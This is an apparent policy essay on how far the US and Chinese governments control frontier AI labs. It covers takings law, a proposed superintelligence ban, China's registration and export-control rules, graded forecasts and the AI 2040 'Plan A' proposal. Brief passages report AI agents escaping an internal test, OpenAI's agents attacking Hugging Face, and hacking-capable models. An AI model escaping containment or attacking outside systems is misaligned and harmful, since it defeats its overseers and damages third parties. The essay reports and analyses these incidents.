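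Restricting a lab costs the government much less than taking it over. If an order delays a model and the lab loses a tenth of its value, or $100 billion, the owners may receive no compensation. Courts weigh how much harm a restriction does, what the owners could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. Owners who keep most of the value usually lose these cases. The compensation rule therefore pushes a government that wants control toward contracts, conditions and orders, as Cheng and Katzke predicted in 2024.

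The government might want only a copy of the model weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so a forced copy could require compensation too. But the Court also held that a company cannot claim a taking if it handed over its data knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose it. A lab that agrees by contract to deliver its weights could similarly weaken a later takings claim.

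None of this makes nationalization impossible. Congress has approved very large sums in emergencies before, and a market crash could make a lab cheap. The cost mostly means that Congress would have to vote on a takeover, which *Youngstown* probably requires anyway.

### A proposed ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would intervene more deeply than the accord or the state laws, since several labs are trying to build the superintelligent AI it would ban. It would not give the government ownership of any lab.

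The list of precursors is the bill's most disputed part. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the list would criminalize AI that people already use. The sponsors have reason to include precursors, since a ban that applied only after someone had built superintelligence would come too late. But a ban that applies earlier is likely to cover more ordinary products.

Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This would be closer to what worries many safety researchers, but lawmakers would still have to decide which uses of AI in labs' everyday work to allow. An engineer who asks Claude to fix an error in a training program is using AI to improve AI, and so is a lab that lets a thousand agents design its next model unsupervised over a weekend. A workable law would have to permit the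 first and prohibit the second, perhaps by limiting how much of the research AI may do without human review.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in its present form. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has promised not to put "brakes" on AI, could veto the bill if it passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

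In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban. A public disaster could make such demands much more popular, and supporters would then save time by having a bill already written. Without a disaster, Congress seems more likely to require audits or testing, which some of the companies have already said they would accept.

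## China's government and its AI companies

American officials spent much of 2026 looking for a lawful way to check AI models before release. China has required such a check since 2023 for chatbots and other generative AI services open to the public, though mainly for a different purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies control of information as a central goal of the 2023 rules and of China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

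Under the 2023 rules, companies must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion and register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Technical guidance from 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The regulator publishes the names of registered services and had listed 346 by the end of March 2025. Outsiders know much less about what officials ask for in private before approving a service.

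The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. If a Chinese lab's agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, registration would not have prevented it.

### Party committees, shares, chips and passports

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any company with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to support its work. Every large Chinese AI lab therefore almost certainly has one. There is very little public evidence that these organizations influence what a lab trains or releases.

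State investment is better documented. In 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and city-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the lab Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad, started with money from a private hedge fund.

The state also buys very small stakes, often called golden shares, that carry special rights. Company records show that state-linked investors took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021, with the right to appoint one of its three directors, and 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both subsidiaries handled online content, so these stakes are better evidence of control over news and video than over AI research.

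Guidance on chips is partly public. In July 2025 the internet regulator announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering another Nvidia chip.

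The evidence that the government restricts travel is weaker still, because it comes from two news reports that aren't based on a published order. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, but the company could have been doing this on its own to protect its secrets.

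The government sometimes gives binding orders in public. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, and ordered the companies to undo the deal. This order is level 4 on the involvement scale.

### From chatbots to exports

For three years after the 2023 rules, most new Chinese requirements concerned how companies develop and offer AI at home. In April 2026, ten agencies issued measures on ethics reviews. These are part of a system that relies mainly on institutions to review their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Three more steps in July covered ethics, agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes them as a move from broad principles to detailed rules. China still has no general AI law. The legislature included one in its work plans for 2025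 and 2026 but, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, has published no official draft.

Starting in June, China's commerce ministry led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Yet in August the internet regulator published a five-year plan to help Chinese digital companies, including AI firms, compete abroad, as the Trivium China Podcast discussed.

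The draft of October 16, 2026 is meant to serve both aims. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, need a license for a restricted one, and can freely export any other once they register the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The details below come from the ministry's answers to reporters, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), and from two news reports, Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

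| Treatment in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents for defense or critical infrastructure |
| License | Models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws; designs for some AI chips |
| Near-automatic license | Publishing AI technology as open source; a Chinese company's own data centers abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
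| No control | Use through a website, an app or a programming interface (API); small versions that run on a user's device; technology already public |

The commerce ministry's draft would apply only when restricted technology leaves China. A Norwegian who uses a Chinese model through its website receives answers but no weights, so the draft would not cover that use. The US order against Fable 5 in June, by contrast, treated the same kind of use as an export.

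The size threshold is easy to check but crude. Chan names two models above it, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, but a smaller model with better training can be better at hacking. A lab could also stay under the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The clause on world-leading abilities might cover such models, if officials can say clearly which abilities they mean.

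Installing a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers would normally need a license, while publishing its weights for everyone would need only a near-automatic one. Once published, the technology would be public and outside the controls. This arrangement makes more sense if officials want Chinese open models to keep spreading, but want to hear about each one first, than if they simply want to stop powerful models from spreading.

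Companies already have to give that notice. Until the final catalog takes effect, the commerce ministry requires them to register before exporting any listed technology (商务部, 2026). The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, as it would in a sale like that of Manus. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by sending a notice, which would let it single out one company.

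A company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then reports the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The announcement's summary of what to report does not mention safety tests, so officials would not learn from a registration how dangerous the model leaving the country is.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading lab, had both registered within a week and then published models and licensed them abroad, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which relayed an account tied to state television. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange and said it covered some unreleased models. A startup founder told 财联社 that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). A clear rule could lead them to export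 more. But two quick registrations by prominent companies are weak evidence of how the ministry would treat a model it considered dangerous.

### Do Chinese labs simply follow the state?

Chinese companies appear to have some say in the rules that govern them, which is hard to reconcile with a common view in Washington that private Chinese labs do what Beijing tells them. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies all helped shape China's early AI regulations, although the first push came from the party's worries about online content. Officials also softened the 2023 rules after publishing a draft that required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version instead asked companies to take effective steps to make it more accurate. The commerce ministry says it consulted the main companies before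 its October draft.

Chinese labs have their own reasons to release open-weight models, although these releases are the usual example of labs serving national policy. Foreign customers who distrust servers in China can run an open model on their own machines, and a lab that is short of chips does not have to serve every customer itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one and helped attract talent. He had chosen that approach before DeepSeek became famous and senior leaders began inviting him to meetings. The state also benefits from open releases, because developers around the world come to depend on Chinese technology.

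Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models in 2024, and the company published the weights of a major model only in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models that year but kept the strongest one closed. Beijing does not seem to have punished either company for holding models back, so commercial interest explains their choices better than a state order to publish would.

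The government's and the labs' interests may diverge as models get better at hacking, since nobody can recall published weights. So far the labs have kept publishing. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download while the October draft was still open for comment, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. The registration rule added a step for DeepSeek and MiniMax, but they would probably have released their models without it. A refused license would be a much better test of whether the government or the lab decides.

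Beijing wants to replace Nvidia's chips, but Chinese labs want whichever chips train their next model fastest. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training while still trying to use Huawei's chips to run the finished model. If the report is right, DeepSeek seriously tried to do what the state wanted and then put its own product first, and officials tolerated this.

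Neither case involved open defiance. The leading Chinese labs all comply with the government's rules on political content, and none has taken the government to court as Anthropic did. A lab that disagreed with the government would be unwise to say so publicly, so it is hard to tell which labs share the state's aims and which are afraid to oppose them.

### How each side's fears feed the other's

The Cairo Review describes how the American and Chinese governments each mistake the other's partial control of AI companies for full militarization. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a private company's values limit its use of an important technology. Many American analysts believe that Beijing has already effectively nationalized its labs.

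The US government has acted on that belief. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, saying the company helped modernize China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in their country's military industry, while American labs openly supply theirs. This does not settle the question, because secret work would leave little public evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that Chinese labs are more militarized than American ones.

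Each side can then use the other's restrictions to justify its own. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told the Global Times that some countries hold back China's research while forcing China to hand over technology, and that the catalog stops them from "cherry-picking" the best of that technology. An analyst whom Chan quotes also saw the draft as a response to Western restrictions. The timing fits that explanation, since the talks in Beijing began in June 2026, the month of the order against Fable 5. The commerce ministry says that the draft targets no country and that the aim is to keep hacking tools away from criminals. Both motives could be real, since Chinese officials had also just learned what a model like Mythos could do.

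### What Trump and Xi agreed

The same fears gave the two governments a reason to talk. According to The Cairo Review, a dialogue on frontier models was up for discussion at the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

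A channel like this could matter a great deal. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government unless US officials quickly explained what had happened. But US officials can report only what they know, and labs can be slow to disclose such incidents, as OpenAI was with Australia.

By October 2, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with that position, because rivals can warn each other about accidents without sharing research or slowing down.

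Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

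That gap matters because an earlier, narrower promise was put in writing. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but without a text neither side can say which ones, or what counts as involvement.

### What would lead either government to take over a lab

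The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward nationalization: a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, a major advance that officials discover too late or cannot evaluate, military dependence on private models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Its list of triggers for Beijing overlaps with this one but gives more weight to obedience and political order. Chinese leaders might act if an indispensable lab resisted their guidance, if a model caused a serious accident or spread politically sensitive information beyond their control, or if a crisis over Taiwan or sanctions threatened the supply of computing power. They might also act if labs relied on foreign data centers or investors in ways Beijing found unacceptable. Perhaps the most important trigger would be an American lab crossing a dangerous threshold while China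 still depended on private companies with other priorities. A breakthrough in either country could therefore lead the other country's government to take over its own labs.

These triggers seem to predict government control better than government ownership. The review describes Mythos as an early version of the first American trigger, but Washington responded with orders and testing agreements. Beijing has even less need to buy a lab, because it can tighten licenses, allocate computing power or demand access while leaving the company in private hands. The review calls this "state steering".

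The involvement scale shows where the two systems differ:

| Level | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few state laws on frontier developers | National rules for all public generative AI services |
| 1 | Labs let CAISI test models by agreement | Compulsory checks leave less room for consent |
| 2 | Defense and intelligence agencies use frontier models | State investment and purchasing; the labs' military role is unclear |
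| 3 | OpenAI staggers the release of GPT-5.6 | Reported advice on chips and travel |
| 4 | Orders against Anthropic | The blocked sale of Manus |
| 5 | No leading lab | No leading private lab, though state-backed institutes also train models |

Registration of public models is hard to assign to a single level. It comes from a general rule, which is level 0, but officials apply it to one service at a time and can keep that service off the market, which has much the same effect as level 4. The United States has no open equivalent, and Trump's June order expressly rules one out. However, Chinese officials check mainly for forbidden content, while American officials intervened in June over hacking. Until the October draft, Washington had arguably gone further than Beijing in restricting models for what they could do.

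The larger difference is that a Chinese lab risks more by refusing a government request. An American lab that refuses may face an order, but it can challenge that order in court. A Chinese lab needs its government's permission to launch its products, and often relies on it for investment and computing power. Its executives therefore have more reason to agree before anyone makes a formal request, so a record of published orders will understate the state's influence more in China than in the United States.

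## How well the forecasts did, and what the newer ones expect

By December 2026 the US government had given binding orders to individual AI companies, but neither it nor the Chinese government had taken over a leading private lab. The table compares this record with what forecasters had expected. One of its claims comes from FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecasting group's review of AI 2027 a year after its publication.

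"Early" means an event came before its predicted date, and "late" means the date passed without it. "Open" means the date has not arrived or public evidence cannot settle the question.

| Claim | Made | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a US government project to build AGI is underway by 2027 or 2028 | June 2024 | Officials test and sometimes restrict models, but the labs are still separate companies | Open |
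| Aschenbrenner: openly published models fade, so guarding American labs keeps rivals behind | June 2024 | Chinese labs publish models that trail the best by some months | Wrong |
| Cheng and Katzke: officials add stronger controls over time without merging or buying the labs | August 2024 | Contracts, then a supply-chain designation and an export-control order, but no merger or purchase | Right |
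| AI safety writers: officials quietly influence the labs for about a year before any order | March 2025 | The first known requests to limit a model came after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic | Open |
| AI 2027: the leading lab is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | April 2025 | Zero to two months, by the AI 2027 team's own estimate | Wrong |
| AI 2027: the Pentagon contracts with the leading lab in late 2026 | April 2025 | Four labs had contracts by July 2025 | Early |
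| AI 2027: officials examine a model too dangerous to release in February 2027 | April 2025 | Government testers had examined Mythos by April 2026 | Early |
| AI 2027 (implied): no official asks a lab to hold back a release before August 2027 | April 2025 | In June 2026 officials restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to stage a launch | Wrong |
| AI 2027: the White House plans to take rival labs' data centers under the DPA in August 2027 | April 2025 | The Pentagon threatened to use the law for a different purpose | Open |
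| AI 2027: officials join a committee that manages the leading lab in October 2027 | April 2025 | The date has not arrived | Open |
| FutureSearch: the US government gets increasingly involved | April 2026 | An export-control order, a staged launch and a White House accord followed | Right |
| Cowen: officials let Fable 5 return, perhaps with more safeguards | June 2026 | Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter | Right |

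No claim was judged "late", mainly because the boldest ones are dated 2027 or 2028. Contracts and early access to models came sooner than AI 2027 predicted, while every prediction of a takeover is still unresolved. FutureSearch's claim was easy to get right, since almost any new action by officials would have fitted it.

AI 2027 missed the disputes over releases because its fictional lab does not release its most dangerous models. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, so officials had a product to restrict. AI 2027 also overestimated the leading lab's advantage. This affects the rest of its story, since the White House has less reason to tie itself to one lab when that lab has close rivals.

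### Bringing the older reviews up to date

In mid-2026, two years after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, one reader graded eight of its predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open, and two were too early to grade. The prediction of a government project was one of the open ones, and nothing since then has settled it. The White House accord left the companies in charge of their own labs, which is some evidence against a government project in 2027. But Aschenbrenner expected governments to react late and then all at once, so a slow start is consistent with his forecast and makes it hard to refute before its deadline.

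The prediction marked wrong was that open models would fade. This matters for the government's role because Aschenbrenner wanted the state to guard the labs' secrets. If a rival can download a nearly equal model a few months later, guarding the secrets only delays the rival's access to the technology. A commenter objected that open models were still too far behind to make the race less urgent. That may be true, and officials did treat a few months' lead in hacking as important when they restricted Mythos 5. But open models that lag by only a few months have not faded, so the verdict seems fair.

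The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, graded its own predictions in February 2026. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. Scores on a standard programming test were 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

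These grades cover only 2025, before the government does much in the story. In one passage set in late 2025, the fictional lab assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. The team graded the hacking and biological abilities that the passage mentions, but not the assurance.

If AI progress continues at 65% of the predicted speed, the 30 months between AI 2027's publication and its joint committee would become 46, moving the committee from October 2027 to about February 2029. If officials respond only to what AI can do, their other steps should have come later too. But the Pentagon signed contracts early, and officials were fighting over releases in 2026. Officials may act on less capable AI than AI 2027 assumed, or they may have been reacting to other things, as in the Pentagon's argument with Anthropic over contract terms.

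The 65% figure is probably out of date. AI 2027 forecast that AI would make the leading lab's algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and thought AI's help explained most of the change. The two numbers measure different things, so they can't confirm AI 2027's exact figure, but they suggest that AI's effect on research, which the AI Futures Project had found to be behind schedule, has largely caught up with the forecast.

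### When a likeness is not a hit

FutureSearch set passages from AI 2027 beside real events and found "an unnerving number of parallels", but admitted that it could not measure how many of the story's details were right or how nearly right they were. Some of the parallels are much closer than others.

The best forecast concerns hacking. In the AI 2027 scenario, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to write code and browse the web. Anthropic's testers later attributed Mythos's hacking abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The scenario could easily have been wrong about either the ability or its cause.

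The parallel involving the Defense Production Act is much weaker. In AI 2027, the White House plans to use the act to take computing power from the rivals of a lab it favors. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make a supplier drop two contract terms.

FutureSearch also compared the designation of Anthropic with a passage in which the fictional lab sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" who officials fear could be leakers. The two events have little in common beyond distrust of people who care about safety. In the passage, employees lose access to secret work inside a favored lab, whereas Anthropic is a company that lost military contracts. The appeals court's September ruling for the Pentagon, which came after FutureSearch made the comparison, hasn't made the events more alike.

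Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, makes a similar comparison in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), crediting the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". AI 2027 did predict tension between a lab and its government, but not that officials would take a product off the market over the company's objections.

Long scenarios resemble some real events by chance. Suppose a story contains 40 statements about government, and each has a 15% chance of resembling some event in the next year even if its author knows nothing. On average, six statements will seem correct, and an article that left out the other 34 could make the scenario look impressive.

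A grader can avoid this by writing down, before looking at the news, who has to act, against whom, with what power and by when. Checking whether a rival forecast fits the event equally well also helps. For example, the Pentagon contracts do little to favor AI 2027 over Cheng and Katzke, because both expected the government to use contracts.

Forecasts can also be graded too strictly. Nobody in 2025 seems to have described a letter about foreign nationals that would shut down a chatbot for Americans, so a grader who required that detail would fail everyone. Cheng and Katzke deserve credit for their broader claim that officials would use existing powers without buying the labs, because they made it in advance and a merger would have proved it wrong.

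### FutureSearch's dates

FutureSearch helped with the original AI 2027 timeline forecasts and was the most cautious of the groups involved. Its forecasts are about a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading lab does, but much faster and more cheaply. In AI 2027, a lab starts using such systems widely in March 2027.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
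|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | Late 2029 | About mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | Early 2032 | About mid-2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2032 | 2031 |

A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The April 2026 dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland are approximate, because FutureSearch reports only that both men moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's milestone also changed slightly, since he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI has to be to automate coding. The length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months, compared with every five and a half before, and new coding agents had impressed both men.

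FutureSearch expected a later date than the others because of research bottlenecks, the labs' commercial distractions, and government intervention. It did not publish a separate estimate of how much delay government would cause. When it moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031, it wrote that all three obstacles now seemed very real but asked whether they would "really slow down development that much".

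The events of 2026 support that doubt. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days and OpenAI's staged launch lasted 13 days, but both companies could keep building their next models. The order against Anthropic probably slowed some research, because it barred the company's foreign employees from the two models for two weeks. OpenAI's training pauses interrupted research for longer, and the company imposed those itself.

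Government can also speed AI up. Defense contracts bring labs money, and in AI 2027 the president gives the leading lab most of its rivals' computing power. A forecast that treats intervention only as a source of delay therefore assumes that officials will be more worried about AI than eager to have it. A forecast that estimated the two effects separately would be much easier to check.

### AI 2040: a recommendation with forecasts inside it

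Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 to be accurate, but their next large scenario, *AI 2040*, describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The AI Futures Project published it on July 9, 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the proposal as slowing everything down so the world is ready when superintelligence comes.

The scenario predicts that without intervention, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030. That is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, while Kokotajlo expects it somewhat sooner. The scenario recommends that the United States make a deal with China in 2029, then predicts what would follow. Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains that the team assumed wise American leaders but tried to make every other country behave as it really would. China's agreement is therefore meant to be believable, but the American proposal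 is only what the team hopes will happen.

Before the deal, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and the race continues. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described the main choices the next president would face, from fastest to slowest:

- **Plan D:** race ahead at full speed.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months for safety while staying ahead of China, whose labs he put about six months behind.
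- **Plan B:** do the same, but also hold China back with strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan A:** agree with China on a slowdown that both sides can verify.
- **Plan S:** agree to shut advanced AI development down.

Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for huge data centers. The authors estimate this would locate 98.5% of them. All these chips go to registered sites, where inspectors from both countries check how companies use them. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

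### What governments would control inside the labs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and the others would stay in business and keep training their own models. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator. But the labs would lose control of three decisions they now make themselves.

The labs would no longer choose how fast to improve their models. The governments would cap capability and raise the cap at the same time in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend years using systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

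The labs would also have to publish their training methods and nearly everything that happened in their research data centers, so that outsiders could spot a dangerous practice or a hidden loyalty to the company's leaders. Customers' conversations would stay private. Governments could keep research out of the data centers that serve customers by limiting the connections between chips there, which would make training at those sites very inefficient.

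Finally, the plan would let governments destroy the new data centers in case the deal collapses after years of building. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it roughly ten times as fast. At that speed, going from fully automated research to superintelligence might take about five weeks if it would have taken a year before the deal. The United States and China would therefore each have switches that can disable the other's new data centers. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new sites in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

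Plan A is hard to place on the involvement scale. Its limits would apply to every lab, so formally they are level 0. But two governments would decide how capable the next models may be and where companies may train them, which is close to directing development (level 5), even though the owners would keep their shares.

### Objections to Plan A

Many critics reject the premise of Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. Lee doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz disagrees, but accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, since the sacrifices it requires would then achieve little. Fast progress in 2026 weakens the argument that nothing dramatic is coming, but does not settle how powerful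 a superintelligence would be.

Others think that neither government would sign. Alexander replies that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That is a better reason for China to sign than for the United States, whose labs would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead. Trump's meetings with Xi in late 2026 produced an incident channel and vague talk of guardrails, which is much less than allowing inspectors into each other's data centers. But Mowshowitz points out that Washington's response to Mythos would also have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

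A deal could also break down. Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the New START arms treaty, which expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. He uses these failures to argue against waiting too long. A country could also hide the last 1.5% of chips, though the authors calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence with them. And if training methods keep improving, a small laboratory might eventually build a dangerous model with chips that inspectors don't track.

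Meeting the demand to publish all research could worsen that last danger by spreading efficient methods to everyone. One critic wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research instead. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but he was open to stronger measures if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. The plan also includes measures to slow improvements in algorithms, but because it relies on counting chips, it gets weaker as each chip becomes more useful.

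The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement settles very little. In one scene, American officials want to ban a training practice that Chinese officials think is fine, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. The critique calls this a channel for bargaining by force rather than a deal. *total research transparency would be nice* is more favorable and treats openness as the way countries would decide on the rules. Both descriptions seem accurate. Countries that can see the same evidence should be able to bargain better, but the arrangement doesn't guarantee that the safer side has more power.

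Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people could make superintelligence safe with anything like current methods, even with a decade of help from expert-level AI. He thinks they would probably reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved, but this meets his objection only if leaders recognize that the problem is unsolved. He still sees some value in the attempt, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose Plan S.

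The most relevant objection about the government's role came from a reader of the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, who asked why its five plans do not include a simple government takeover of the labs. The reader argued that if voters dislike AI companies and politicians compete to offer dramatic solutions in 2028, nationalization would be an obvious promise. This political point is good, but the reader also thought the Defense Production Act already provides the legal authority, which is doubtful after the Supreme Court's 1952 steel mills ruling.

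Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he would not recommend a government takeover because, if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could nationalize them and put one man in control of all the AIs. His objection is not a reason to think a takeover unlikely, so a list of what the president might actually do in 2029 should probably include it.

Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, thought the scenario reinforced the idea of a race with China and made it hard to tell hopes from forecasts. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo might be right about the race. He also regrets that so little happens in the story before the international deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

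Larsen (2026), *Plan A*, answers critics in general by saying that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much detail. This detail makes Plan A easier to criticize than vaguer proposals, but no more likely to happen. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, says it "isn't likely to happen".

### Published odds, and what they count

In an interview from late July 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that the authors gave "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance of happening. On August 3, Lawfare's host read out Kokotajlo's own revised numbers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. Plan A gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost, so the other seven must have gone to other outcomes.

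Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Multiplying his 18% chance of adoption by the 85% chance of then avoiding catastrophe gives about a 15% chance that governments adopt the plan and catastrophe is avoided.

The first estimate depends heavily on what counts as "something like it." A treaty with joint control of chips and published research would clearly count. Forecasters might disagree about whether an agreement to let inspectors watch the ten largest training runs would count, and such an agreement would be much easier to negotiate.

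None of these numbers is a probability of nationalization. A president could follow Plan B, C or D with private labs, with one merged government project, or with something in between. Questions about state control need careful wording too, as some invented ones show when applied to the facts of December 2026:

| Question about the US government | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it own most of a frontier lab? | No |
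| Has it given a binding order about a named frontier model? | Yes, in June 2026 |
| Does a lab need its approval to release a frontier model? | No under Trump's June order, but critics on the left and right say yes in practice |
| Does it direct frontier AI development? | No, though under Plan A either answer would be defensible |

Two forecasters could predict the same events and still give very different odds of "mandatory licensing" or "federal control". One might count only a law passed by Congress, while the other also counts a phone call from the government that no company dares to ignore. Without a rule for deciding what counts, readers can learn little from the odds about what a forecaster expects to happen.

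### Two forecasters who agree about AI

Forecasters answering the same question can also disagree about different parts of the answer. A conditional forecast shows where they disagree by giving separate odds for each level of AI capability. The invented example below gives the odds that the US government directs development at a frontier lab, or owns one, by the end of 2030 (level 5).

| State of AI by the end of 2030 | Chance of this state | Chance of level 5 in this state | Contribution |
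|---|---|---|---|
| People still do most AI research | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| AI does much of the research under close human direction | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| AI does nearly all of the research | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.136 |

Multiplying the two chances in each row and adding the results gives 13.6%. A second forecaster accepts every number except one. She thinks that if AI does nearly all of the research, the government's chance of reaching level 5 is 0.60 rather than 0.30. That row then contributes 0.180, which raises the total to 22.6%.

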